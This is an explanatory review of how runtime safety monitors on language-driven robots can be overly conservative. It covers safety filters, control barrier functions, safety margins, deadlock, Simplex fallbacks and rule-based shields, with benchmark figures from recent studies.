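# The cost of overly conservative runtime safety monitors on foundation-model robots

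## What a safety monitor on a language-driven robot does, and when it is too cautious

A foundation-model robot relies on a large pretrained neural network for perception, planning or control, usually one that takes instructions in ordinary language. These networks make mistakes that their builders cannot list in advance, so engineers often add a runtime monitor, a separate component that assesses risk while the robot is operating. When the monitor signals danger, the robot stops, slows, changes its motion or drops its plan. Some of these interventions prevent accidents, but an overly cautious monitor also interrupts the robot when it is doing nothing dangerous. The task then fails or takes longer, or someone has to restart the robot.

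Robots of this kind are still uncommon. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that most robots at work today are single-purpose industrial units, of which there are about 5 million. Manufacturers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and are projected to ship around 82,000 in 2026.

### From an instruction to a motion

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen". Some robots use a language model as a planner, which translates the instruction into a series of skills the robot can already perform, such as moving to a named place or grabbing a named object. Here, the robot would go to the kitchen, grab the bottle and come back. Other robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), such as OpenVLA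 or π0.5, which maps camera images and the instruction directly to robot motions. In either design, the part of the robot that chooses the next action is called the policy, and a fast lower-level controller turns the chosen motion into motor commands.

These layers run at very different speeds. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation systems in which a slow layer tracks the task once or twice a second while a fast policy reacts more than twenty times a second. A check on the plan can therefore take several tenths of a second, but a check on the motion has to finish within a twentieth of a second.

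Kim, Chen and colleagues place the monitor beside this stack, where it turns the outputs of perception, planning and control into risk signals for two gates. The decision gate checks the plan before the robot carries it out. If the plan for the bottle of water leads to the cupboard with the bleach, this gate should reject it and trigger either a new plan or a question to the user. The action gate checks the motion commands during execution. Even when the plan is sensible, the arm may be about to swing into an open cupboard door, and this gate then slows the arm, bends its path or stops it. Neither gate can replace the other, because a motion filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife blade-first is a bad idea, and a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision.

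### The perfect filter

We can only call an intervention excessive if we have a standard for how much was necessary. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) sets out control theory's standard in general form. A safety filter passes safe actions unchanged and alters or replaces the others. Let *x* be the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds, *u* the action that the policy proposes, and *d* a disturbance, meaning anything the model of the world fails to predict, within some bounded set *D*. The next state is *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*). The designers also specify a failure set *F* of states that the robot must never enter.

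A robot that is outside *F* now may still be unable to avoid entering it later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but will. Safety therefore depends on whether the robot is in the largest safe set, Ω\*, which contains every state from which some way of acting keeps it out of *F* forever, whatever disturbance in *D* occurs. If a car is *s* metres from the wall, approaching at *v* metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by one metre per second every second, its stopping distance is *v*²/2 metres. Ω\* then contains exactly the states with *v*² ≤ 2*s*, so the highest safe speed eight metres from the wall is four metres per second.

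From Ω\* follows the set of safe actions in each state:

U_safe(*x*) = { *u* : *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) lies in Ω\* for every *d* in *D* }

The perfect filter, also called the least-restrictive filter, is a rule φ with two properties:

φ(*x*, *u*) = *u* whenever *u* is in U_safe(*x*)

φ(*x*, *u*) is some member of U_safe(*x*) otherwise

The filter changes an action only if that action could take the robot out of the largest safe set. At eight metres and three metres per second, the driver may still accelerate a little, but at four metres per second the filter allows only full braking. This rule does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. The filter may switch to a separate safe controller or pick the safe action closest to the proposed one. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) shows on a worked example that picking the closest safe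 action gives smoother motion.

Conservatism now has an exact meaning. A filter is too conservative to the extent that it changes actions that were already safe:

conservatism = P( φ(*x*, *u*) ≠ *u* | *u* is in U_safe(*x*) )

Suppose a filter limits the car to two metres per second at eight metres from the wall, although the car could stop in time from any speed up to four. The limit only affects a driver who would go faster than two. Conservatism therefore depends on both the filter and the policy it filters, and the probability is taken over the states and actions that come up in actual work. The size of each change also matters, since a slight bend in the path disrupts the work less than a dead stop.

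The definition also depends on *F* and *D*, both of which people choose. If the designers assume worse disturbances than the robot will actually meet, Ω\* shrinks, and even a filter that is perfect in theory will stop the robot needlessly. The choice of *F* can matter just as much. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a violation if the robot displaces a bystander object by more than five millimetres. If a monitor halts the arm before it nudges a salt shaker six millimetres, the stop is correct by that rule but needless for an owner who doesn't mind the shaker being moved.

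Nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Hsu and colleagues explain that the standard numerical method uses a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it impractical beyond about six. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint, and the objects on the table add more. Engineers therefore settle for a smaller safe set that they can verify. *Some* safe set is easy to find, because a robot that stands still among stationary objects will never hit them, but such a robot is of little use. Less extreme overcaution has occurred in practice: early social robots froze in crowds, and prototype self-driving cars took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. The perfect filter remains useful as a yardstick and in theory. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably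 Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy trained under one need not lose any long-run performance.

### Four outcomes of a check

For a single check, the same idea gives four possible outcomes, which Hobbs and colleagues classify like the results of a statistical test.

| | Continuing would have been safe | Continuing would have caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor lets the robot continue | Correct pass | Missed hazard |
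| Monitor intervenes | False stop | Correct stop |

The acceptable rate of each kind of error depends on the machine. A lift door must almost never fail to detect a person in the doorway, but it can occasionally reopen for no reason, because people can take the stairs. An aircraft system that takes over the controls must have extremely few false alarms.

The table depends on what the robot would have done, which nobody can observe once the robot has stopped. Researchers can get around this in a simulator. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of robot and policy every eight or ten steps, restored it, and let the robot either continue or carry out a scripted recovery. They ran 128,340 such branches. It takes less work to let the monitor run without acting on its alarms and see how the episodes end. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) formalizes this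 method in the usual way. The monitor computes a score from everything observed so far and fires when the score first exceeds a threshold δ. Its false positive rate is the probability that it fires before the time limit in an episode that ends in success. Lowering δ makes the monitor fire earlier but also raises more false alarms.

"Success" in that formula means that the robot completed its task, even if it caused harm along the way. A failure detector is scored as correct when it stops a robot that was fumbling harmlessly, and as wrong when it stops one that had knocked over a glass but was about to deliver the cup. Its false stops are therefore not directly comparable with those of a collision filter.

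### Why success alone and safety alone both mislead

Five measures recur in studies of monitored robots:

- Success rate: the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, safely or not.
- Collision-free rate: the share of trials without a collision. Some studies count every kind of safety violation instead.
- Safe success rate: the share of trials in which the robot completes the task with no safety violation.
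- Intervention rate: how often the monitor changes something, as a share either of control steps or of trials. The two can differ enormously.
- Completion time. If researchers average it over completed trials only, it can fall when a monitor makes the slow, difficult trials fail.

An invented example shows how they pull apart. Four versions of one robot attempt the same 100 trials.

| Version | Task completed | No violation | Completed with no violation | Trials with an intervention |
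|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 90 | 70 | 65 | 0 |
| Monitor that blocks every command | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Strict monitor | 50 | 98 | 49 | 70 |
| Well-fitted monitor | 85 | 96 | 83 | 30 |

A robot without a monitor scores best on success, and one that never moves scores best on safety. Safe success correctly ranks the well-fitted monitor first, but it also ranks the strict monitor below no monitor at all. An owner for whom a violation means a scalded child would not accept that ranking, because the robot commits two violations with the strict monitor and thirty without one. The intervention rate can also mislead, because it counts correct and false stops together. Only 30 of the trials go wrong without a monitor, so at least 40 of the strict monitor's 70 interventions occurred in trials that needed none.

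Task success and safety also diverge on real robots. Fan and colleagues report that fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their trials on the tabletop tasks of SafeVLA-Bench, yet between 18% and 28% of their trials contained a violation. *SafeStage* (2026) presents a simulated benchmark built around hazards such as a bottle resting on the can that the robot has to move. Across four policies, Luo, Zhang and colleagues found a success rate of 33.74% but a safe success rate of only 9.84%. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate of the four for dangers left behind at the end of a task, 39.33%, but it completed just 10.62% of tasks overall. Luo and colleagues suspect that it looked safe partly because it rarely got as far as putting anything down.

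A less competent robot can also be more dangerous. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorted every simulated episode by task success and safety. Per 100 episodes, OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of the four policies in the main comparison, had 42 safe successes, 6 unsafe successes, 37 safe failures and 15 unsafe failures. The weakest, a smaller imitation-learning policy called ACT, had 20, 12, 31 and 37. More than half of ACT's failures were unsafe, against 29% for OpenVLA-OFT. These policies ran without a monitor, so their safe failures came from clumsiness, not caution. On a monitored robot, safe failures will include both kinds, and only comparing the same policy with and without its monitor can separate them.

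### What a needless intervention costs

A safety monitor need not noticeably reduce a robot's performance. *LabGuard* (2026) describes monitors compiled from written laboratory rules, which intervened at a rate of 0.5% or less in simulated laboratory tasks and did not lower task success. Where false stops are more frequent, the most obvious harm is failed tasks, followed by lost time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time saved and lost by a monitor that stops the robot and resets the scene. A correct stop saves the rest of a doomed attempt, while a false stop throws away a good attempt and adds a reset and a new try. Most attempts by a strong policy succeed, so there are many more chances for a false stop than for a correct one. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first instant would lose more time than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%.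 That limit applies to a setting in which every failure was a timeout. Many more false stops would be justified if missed failures broke things or hurt people.

An overly cautious monitor also takes up people's attention, because a rejected plan often ends in a question to the user and a halted arm may need someone to release it. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes daily. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that wrongly halts 1% of 10,000 safe movements a day produces 100 false stops. If each takes a minute to resolve, they take up more than an hour and a half of somebody's time every day.

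An intervention can also create a hazard. Kim, Chen and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, still holding the pan as the child approaches. They propose dividing caution between the two gates. This thought experiment shows why stopping cannot count as safe by definition. A stop is also an action, and it belongs in U_safe(*x*) only if it leads to a safe state.

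Finally, people switch off monitors that annoy them. The best-documented case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, which takes over from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. One remark is weak evidence, but the designers took the concern seriously. They had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they were no longer willing to continue. From the results, they decided that an automatic pull-up is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In May 2016, the system recovered an F-16 less than 3,000 feet above the Arizona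 desert after its student pilot had passed out in a turn.

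## Control barrier functions and the sources of their caution

Many action gates on robot arms rely on a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that is non-negative when the state is safe. The CBF's inequality limits how fast the robot may approach danger. Nobody can compute the perfect filter for an arm, but a computer can check this inequality at every control step. Excess caution comes mostly from how engineers specify the inequality and is not inherent to using one. Some tasks also fail because the filter picks replacement commands based only on their short-term effects.

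### From a safe set to a permitted command

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard theory. A smooth function *h*(*x*) describes safety, and the safe set contains every state with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For an arm near a box, *h* can be the distance between them minus a margin, so *h* = 0 means that the arm has used up its clearance. The robot moves according to

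ẋ = *b*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, *b*(*x*) is the drift that occurs without any command, and *G*(*x*) gives the effect of the command *u*. The clearance therefore changes at the rate

ḣ(*x*, *u*) = ∇*h*(*x*) · ( *b*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u* )

and the filter permits a command only if

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

The designers choose α, which must be an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the obstacle, α(*h*) is large, so the clearance may shrink quickly. The permitted rate of approach falls as the robot gets closer and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set, so the robot cannot cross it. Nagumo proved the theorem behind this last step in the 1940s. If α(*h*) = γ*h* for some constant γ, the inequality also implies *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−γ*t*), so *h* stays positive if it starts positive. If noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the set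 anyway, *h* becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so the inequality allows only commands that move the robot back toward the set.

Older barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so an arm could back away from a table but never move closer to it. The newer condition is no stricter than necessary. If any controller can keep the robot inside a closed and bounded safe set, then under mild assumptions *h* satisfies the condition for some α.

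To interfere as little as possible, the filter looks for the permitted command nearest to the policy's proposal *u*_nom:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*_nom‖² subject to ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

Since ḣ depends linearly on *u*, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the motors, there is even a formula. Let *w* = *G*(*x*)ᵀ∇*h*(*x*), the direction in which a change of command increases the clearance fastest, and let σ = −α(*h*(*x*)) − ḣ(*x*, *u*_nom), the amount by which the proposal falls short. Then

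*u* = *u*_nom if σ ≤ 0, and *u* = *u*_nom + σ*w*/‖*w*‖² otherwise.

Suppose the hand has 2 cm of clearance, α(*h*) = 10*h*, and the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.5 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

### How α sets the speed

If the arm approaches an obstacle head-on with *h* = 0.10 m of clearance beyond its margin, its speed *v* is the rate at which *h* falls, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α(*h*). With α(*h*) = γ*h*, the arm may move at 1.0 m/s when γ = 10 but only 0.1 m/s when γ = 1. If it always moves at the limit, the clearance shrinks as 0.10e^(−γ*t*) and never reaches zero, so the arm avoids the obstacle in both cases. Closing to 0.01 m takes ln(10)/γ seconds, which is about 0.23 s for γ = 10 and 2.3 s for γ = 1.

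A low α also makes the filter intervene earlier. If the policy commands a steady approach at 0.3 m/s, the filter starts slowing the robot at a clearance of 3 cm with γ = 10 and 30 cm with γ = 1. Moving from 30 cm to 1 cm then takes about 1 s with γ = 10 and 3.4 s with γ = 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same choice for filters that work in discrete steps, where α(*h*) = *sh* lets each step use up at most a share *s* of the remaining clearance. At *s* = 1 the filter only checks that the robot stays in the safe set, and as *s* approaches zero it intervenes early and damps the motion.

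*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) explains the reason for choosing a low α: a steep one lets the robot come close at speed and then requires hard braking, possibly harder than its motors can deliver. In the example, an arm that follows *v* = γ*h* has to decelerate at γ²*h*. At 10 cm this is 10 m/s² for γ = 10, but only 0.1 m/s² for γ = 1. A linear α also leaves some of the arm's braking power unused. If the motors can manage 5 m/s², constant braking at that rate would stop the arm from 1.0 m/s within 10 cm. To keep deceleration at or below 5 m/s² over the same distance, a linear α needs γ of about 7 or less, which limits the arm to 0.7 m/s at 10 cm.

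Most filters for arms avoid the question by modeling joint speeds as directly settable and relying on a fast low-level controller to track them. Kim points out that the modeled arm has no inertia, so it stops as soon as the commanded speed is zero. Among stationary objects in this model, a low α therefore adds no safety over a plain rule against entering an obstacle. A low α does protect against what the model leaves out, such as a real arm's delay in stopping, and designers should set α by measuring that delay.

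### A safe set that is too small, and shapes that are too big

When inertia does matter, *h* has to depend on speed as well as distance. Ames and colleagues construct a valid *h* by choosing a backup manoeuvre, such as braking, and setting *h*(*x*) to the smallest clearance that would occur if the robot performed it starting from state *x*. For the earlier car, which can slow by one metre per second every second, full braking gives *h* = *s* − *v*²/2, which describes the largest safe set exactly. If the designers instead choose a gentler manoeuvre that uses half the braking power, the stopping distance becomes *v*², and the highest permitted speed eight metres from the wall drops from 4 to 2.8 metres per second. The filter then refuses speeds between 2.8 and 4 metres per second at that distance, although the car could stop in time from all of them.

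For more complicated machines, engineers often search for *h* among polynomials of a fixed degree, and the best polynomial may also describe a smaller set than necessary. Kim describes planners that discard any route on which the CBF condition fails, so an overly conservative CBF may cause them to report that no route exists when a usable one does.

The way engineers model an obstacle's shape can also make a CBF overly cautious. A CBF needs a smooth *h*, and the distance to a real object is not smooth everywhere, so engineers often wrap objects in spheres or ellipsoids. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these simple shapes because they include space that the object does not occupy. The smallest ellipsoid around a rectangular box is √3 times as wide as the box in each direction and has 2.7 times its volume. Around a milk carton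 10 cm wide, it bulges out by 3.7 cm on each side at its widest. If the carton is 20 cm tall and 10 cm deep, a sphere around it bulges out by more than 7 cm on the same sides. The problem is worse for a bowl, because an ellipsoid also fills the hollow where the hand may have to reach. AEGIS, the filter that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *VLSA*, wraps both the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids, so it treats free space around both as occupied.

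### Margins that close a gap

Engineers add margins because cameras locate objects imprecisely and arms do not follow commands exactly. A gripper 20 cm wide, centered in a 30 cm gap, has 5 cm of clearance on each side. With a 6 cm margin, the filter will keep the gripper out of the gap, even if the policy could steer it through the middle a thousand times without touching anything.

The allowances can easily add up to 6 cm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) fitted ellipsoids to obstacles from simulated camera and depth images, with a median centre error of 2.1 cm. If two milk cartons form the sides of the gap, the 3.7 cm bulge and a 2.1 cm allowance for that error already total 5.8 cm. Each allowance is reasonable alone, but all of them are subtracted from the same 5 cm.

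A margin can also be hidden in the inequality. To cover delays and sensor errors, Wilkinson and colleagues require that ḣ + α(*h*) exceed zero by an amount that grows with the steepness of *h*. In the head-on example, where *h* is a distance, this lowers the speed limit from α(*h*) to α(*h*) − *c* for a constant *c*. If *c* = 0.2 m/s, the arm stops 2 cm before the edge of its safe set with α(*h*) = 10*h*, but 20 cm before it with α(*h*) = *h*. A shallow α therefore turns a harmless allowance into one that keeps the arm out of most of a kitchen counter.

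### When constraints conflict

Each obstacle adds its own inequality to the quadratic program, and the command has to satisfy all of them at once. As long as a velocity-controlled arm is inside its safe set and nothing else moves, standing still satisfies them. If the arm is already inside a margin, standing still violates that margin's constraint, and there may be no command that satisfies them all. For example, if a filter with the 6 cm margin is switched on while the gripper is in the middle of the 30 cm gap, *h* = −0.01 m on both sides. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, the constraint on the left requires the gripper to move right at 0.1 m/s or faster, and the constraint on the right requires it to move left at 0.1 m/s or faster, so no command can satisfy both.

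Moving obstacles can cause the same failure, since the arm may have to retreat faster than its motors allow. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) notes that robots with CBF filters sometimes stop prematurely in such scenes because the program has no solution.

What happens next depends on the software. Some filters allow small violations and penalize them heavily in the objective, which keeps the robot moving but weakens the guarantee. Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command and logs the event. In that design, a larger margin does not necessarily make the robot safer, because an excessive margin could leave it unprotected when it is close to something.

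### Deadlock behind an obstacle

Sometimes a robot stops even though every constraint is satisfied and a safe route exists. For example, if the goal lies directly behind a box, the policy steers straight toward the goal, and the filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the box, which leaves no motion at all. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) defines deadlock as a state in which the filtered command is zero but the policy's command is not. In its demonstration, three small wheeled robots blocked each other on the way to their goals, and a person had to resolve the deadlock by hand.

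The filter made no mistake under the strict definition of conservatism, because driving into the box was unsafe and it had to change the command. Even a perfect filter would get stuck if it always chose the safe action nearest to the proposed one, because it would be looking only one step ahead. A person would walk around the box, temporarily moving away from the goal's direction, but a filter that follows this rule never chooses that detour.

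Tuning α does not help much. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that would reach their goal from anywhere without a filter. It proves that the filter can create new resting points only on the boundary of the safe set, and that their location does not depend on α or on which valid *h* describes the set. For a robot moving in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, the number of these points is odd, so there is always at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, where even a slight sideways push sends the robot around the obstacle. If there are three, two are saddle points and the third can trap any robot that comes near. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) shows simulated traps of this kind at both hollow and rounded obstacles.

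Researchers have proposed filters that add a sideways motion or adapt α while the robot moves. Changing α does not move the resting points where a robot can get trapped, so at best it keeps the robot from drifting into one. Removing the resting points is not enough either, because the robot may then circle endlessly near hollow obstacles.

### The cup is also an obstacle

So far *h* has measured only distance. A filter based on distance alone keeps the hand from touching a vase, but also from touching the cup it is supposed to pick up. Hu and colleagues give this as an example of how a naive combination of CBFs and VLAs often becomes overly conservative. They use a vision-language model to identify the single most critical obstacle from the instruction and the scene, and the filter then guards against that object only. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) keeps all obstacles,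 but on the real robot it erases the object to grasp and the place to put it from the obstacle map. Both methods let the hand reach its target by leaving part of the scene unprotected, and both fail if the software identifies the wrong object.

Distance is also a poor guide to which motions are dangerous. Carrying a cup of water over a laptop is risky even with half a metre of clearance, while a dry sponge may pass right above it. An engineer who writes one geometric rule for both must either forbid the sponge or allow the water. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, make the constraints depend on what the robot is holding. Their system builds a three-dimensional map with a label for each object and asks the language model GPT-4o about the held object and each object in the scene. The answers produce three types of constraint:

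- Spatial: the filter extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach, so the cup cannot pass anywhere above it.
- Behavioural: near an object that calls for caution, the filter uses a lower α. In one demonstration α was *h*²/4 instead of *h*², which cuts the permitted rate of approach to a quarter.
- Pose: the hand has to keep the cup upright. The filter treats this as a strong preference, because another hard constraint could leave the program without a solution.

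With the sponge, none of these apply and only collision avoidance remains.

The team tested the filter on a real arm that a person steered by remote control. When the arm carried a cup of water near some books, its motions violated a constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter and in 65% with a filter that knew only about collisions. With the semantic filter, there were no violations in this or any other scene. This shows that the quadratic program enforces the constraints it receives, but the experiment counted violations of the language model's own constraints and did not test whether those constraints were right. A separate test did, using a reference set of more than 50 constraints. The best prompting method found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct, so roughly four in ten were needless restrictions.

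Needless restrictions do not always slow the work down. In a user study on carrying a bottle, people completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the share of time spent in violation fell from 5% to zero. However, an operator who sees the arm resist can steer another way, which a VLA may not have learned to do.

### Guarding the whole arm

If a filter covers only the hand, the forearm can still knock a glass off the table. In 2026, two filters extended the protection along the arm. They differ in how closely they follow the shapes of the arm and its surroundings, so they need different numbers of constraints.

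Agarwal covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and models a single hazard as another. Each of the five adds one constraint against the hazard, and the software moves the hazard's centre when the camera image shows that the object has moved. In simulation, the π0.5 policy performed tasks near hazards that stood still, circled, moved back and forth or slid away. Averaged over six such conditions, the filter lowered the share of trials with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised safe success from 29.4% to 50.4%. Overall task success changed little, from 62.9% to 61.4%. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it.

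Agarwal compared guarding the hand alone with guarding all five parts, using stationary hazards from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 32 cluttered tabletop scenes. Guarding all five parts lowered collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. Task success also fell, from 65.6% to 61.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The share of trials that failed was about the same with no filter (40.0%) as with all five parts guarded (38.4%), but failures without a collision rose from 1.5% of trials to 21.9%. Most of these seem to have replaced failures that involved a collision, so we cannot count them as false stops.

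VLPSA follows the shapes much more closely. It divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks those that contain something, and computes *h* by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

∂²*h*/∂*x*² + ∂²*h*/∂*y*² + ∂²*h*/∂*z*² = *f*, with *f* < 0, and *h* = 0 on every obstacle surface

The solution behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room where all obstacles are kept at zero degrees. It is smooth and positive in free space and drops to zero exactly at the obstacles' surfaces, whatever their shape, so there is no need to model a bowl as an ellipsoid that also covers its empty interior.

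The arm's own surface still has infinitely many points, and the program can only check some of them. In their earlier work on the method, Wilkinson and colleagues solved this by spreading sample points over the arm so that every spot on its surface lies within a distance ε of a sample, and then enlarging all obstacles by ε. If every sample stays out of the enlarged obstacles, the whole surface stays out of the real ones. Using fewer samples requires a thicker buffer. With ε = 10 cm the arm needs 30 points, and with 5 cm it needs 121. At 20 cm or more, the buffers filled so much of the workspace that the program sometimes had no solution. In the 30 cm gap, a 10 cm buffer would shut out the 20 cm gripper, and a 5 cm buffer would leave it no room to move. VLPSA reduces the buffer to 2 cm, which leaves 3 cm on each side of the gripper. It uses 679 points, including points on whatever the robot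 is holding, and each point adds two constraints because the method combines a coarse grid with a fine one.

Wilkinson and colleagues tested VLPSA with π0.5 on 1,600 SafeLIBERO trials, divided equally among four groups of tasks. One group varies the scene layout, another the command, and a third the target object. Tasks in the fourth group chain several steps together.

| Tasks | Success, without → with filter | Collision-free | Safe success |
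|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 57.8% → 72.2% | 20.8% → 89.8% | 19.2% → 66.5% |
| Varied command | 49.8% → 57.8% | 27.8% → 86.8% | 20.0% → 53.2% |
| Varied target object | 49.5% → 39.0% | 26.8% → 94.2% | 20.8% → 38.2% |
| Several steps | 39.5% → 53.0% | 17.0% → 94.0% | 13.2% → 50.2% |
| All | 49.1% → 55.5% | 23.1% → 91.2% | 18.3% → 52.1% |

Adding constraints did not in itself make the robot less capable. When the team removed the points on the held object, collision-free trials fell from 91.2% to 76.7%, and task success fell slightly, from 55.5% to 52.2%. A constraint that matches a real object mostly blocks motions that would have gone wrong. These figures are not comparable with Agarwal's because the two studies define a collision differently and VLPSA received the correct object labels from the simulator.

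Tighter shapes did not solve every problem. In the same tests, AEGIS guarded only the hand against one obstacle and reached about the same safe success as VLPSA, 54.4%, but with three times as many collisions. With varied target objects, VLPSA lowered task success by more than ten percentage points, and 56% of trials ended with neither a collision nor a completed task. Wilkinson and colleagues observed that after the filter pushed the robot off its path, the policy often tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. Other trials failed because the robot needed a longer detour than the policy could plan, especially with something in its hand. A finer grid cannot fix either problem. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to the policy's training demonstrations, which never covered the positions where the filter's corrections take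 the robot.

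## Shields, fallback behaviours and the price of a stop

A barrier-function filter keeps as much of the policy's command as it can. Other supervisors discard the command and hand the robot to a second controller, the fallback, which brakes, retreats or holds still. The drawbacks of this design depend mainly on what the fallback can do, because a robot with a weak fallback has to switch to it early. They also depend on whether stopping is safe, which it may not be for a walking robot or a car at a junction.

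### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The arrangement engineers call Simplex has four parts, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it: a primary controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor that watches for imminent violations, and decision logic that chooses which controller's command reaches the motors. On a foundation-model robot, the primary controller would be the VLA. *S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics among its uses. Engineers can upgrade the primary controller without first proving the new version safe, which suits neural networks that change with every round of training.

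The safety of the whole arrangement rests on the fallback. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller, starting from there, keeps the system within its limits from then on. Let β be the fallback and *R*_β the set of states it can recover from. In the notation of the perfect filter, the switching rule is

φ(*x*, *u*) = *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) lies in *R*_β for every *d* in *D*

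φ(*x*, *u*) = β(*x*) otherwise

The largest safe set Ω\* may also contain states from which the current fallback cannot keep the robot safe but a better one could. The supervisor keeps the robot out of these states too.

Gentler braking shrank the car's safe set in the same way, and the difference can be large for an aircraft. The F-16's fallback is a fixed roll and pull-up. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and pulling out along a circular arc, loses about 140 metres of height if it turns with an acceleration of 4 g, but about 550 metres at 1 g. A supervisor with the weaker manoeuvre therefore has to take control at about four times the height, where most pilots would still have pulled up without its help.

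The switching rule adds more caution. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common method that shrinks the recoverable set by the maximum distance the system could move before the next check. If a robot's hand moves at up to 1 m/s and the supervisor checks it twenty times a second, this margin is 5 cm. At two checks a second, it is 50 cm, which is more than most kitchen tasks allow.

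Engineers traditionally prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in *R*_β, which favours fallbacks simple enough to analyse. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks at runtime. The supervisor lets a command through only if the fallback has a safe escape plan from the state that follows, and otherwise carries out the last plan that passed. The fallback can then be a neural network or an elaborate planner. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands. A more capable fallback should also let the supervisor wait longer before intervening.

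### Shields built from written rules

A shield overrides actions that would break a formal specification. Engineers write the specification in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and software constructs the shield from it automatically. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, built one in 2026 for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits, which encode the feet on the ground, the gait, a speed level from 0 to 15, and whether the robot turns, crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings and the battery. The rules link the two:

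- On slippery terrain, the speed level is always 3 or lower.
- On slopes steeper than level 8, the robot never gallops.
- When the battery is below level 2, the robot never jumps.
- After a speed above level 10, the robot must slow to level 5 or lower.

The software treats the problem as a game against the surroundings, which may change in any way the specification allows. A state is acceptable only if the shield can respond within the rules to every possible sequence of changes that follows. The software produces a table that the robot consults at each step, in about a tenth of a millisecond. If the proposed action leads to an acceptable state, the shield passes it unchanged. Otherwise, it computes a replacement that obeys the rules.

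Acceptable states play the same role here as recoverable states in Simplex, and they depend just as much on what the robot can do next. The rules above let the speed level change freely between steps, so the robot may run until the moment the ground becomes slippery. If the speed could drop by only one level per step and any floor could turn slippery without warning, the shield could never allow more than level 4, even in the middle of a dry hall. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that the surroundings change gradually. One of the example specifications limits the change in slope to two levels per step, but its guarantee holds only where the slope stays within that limit.

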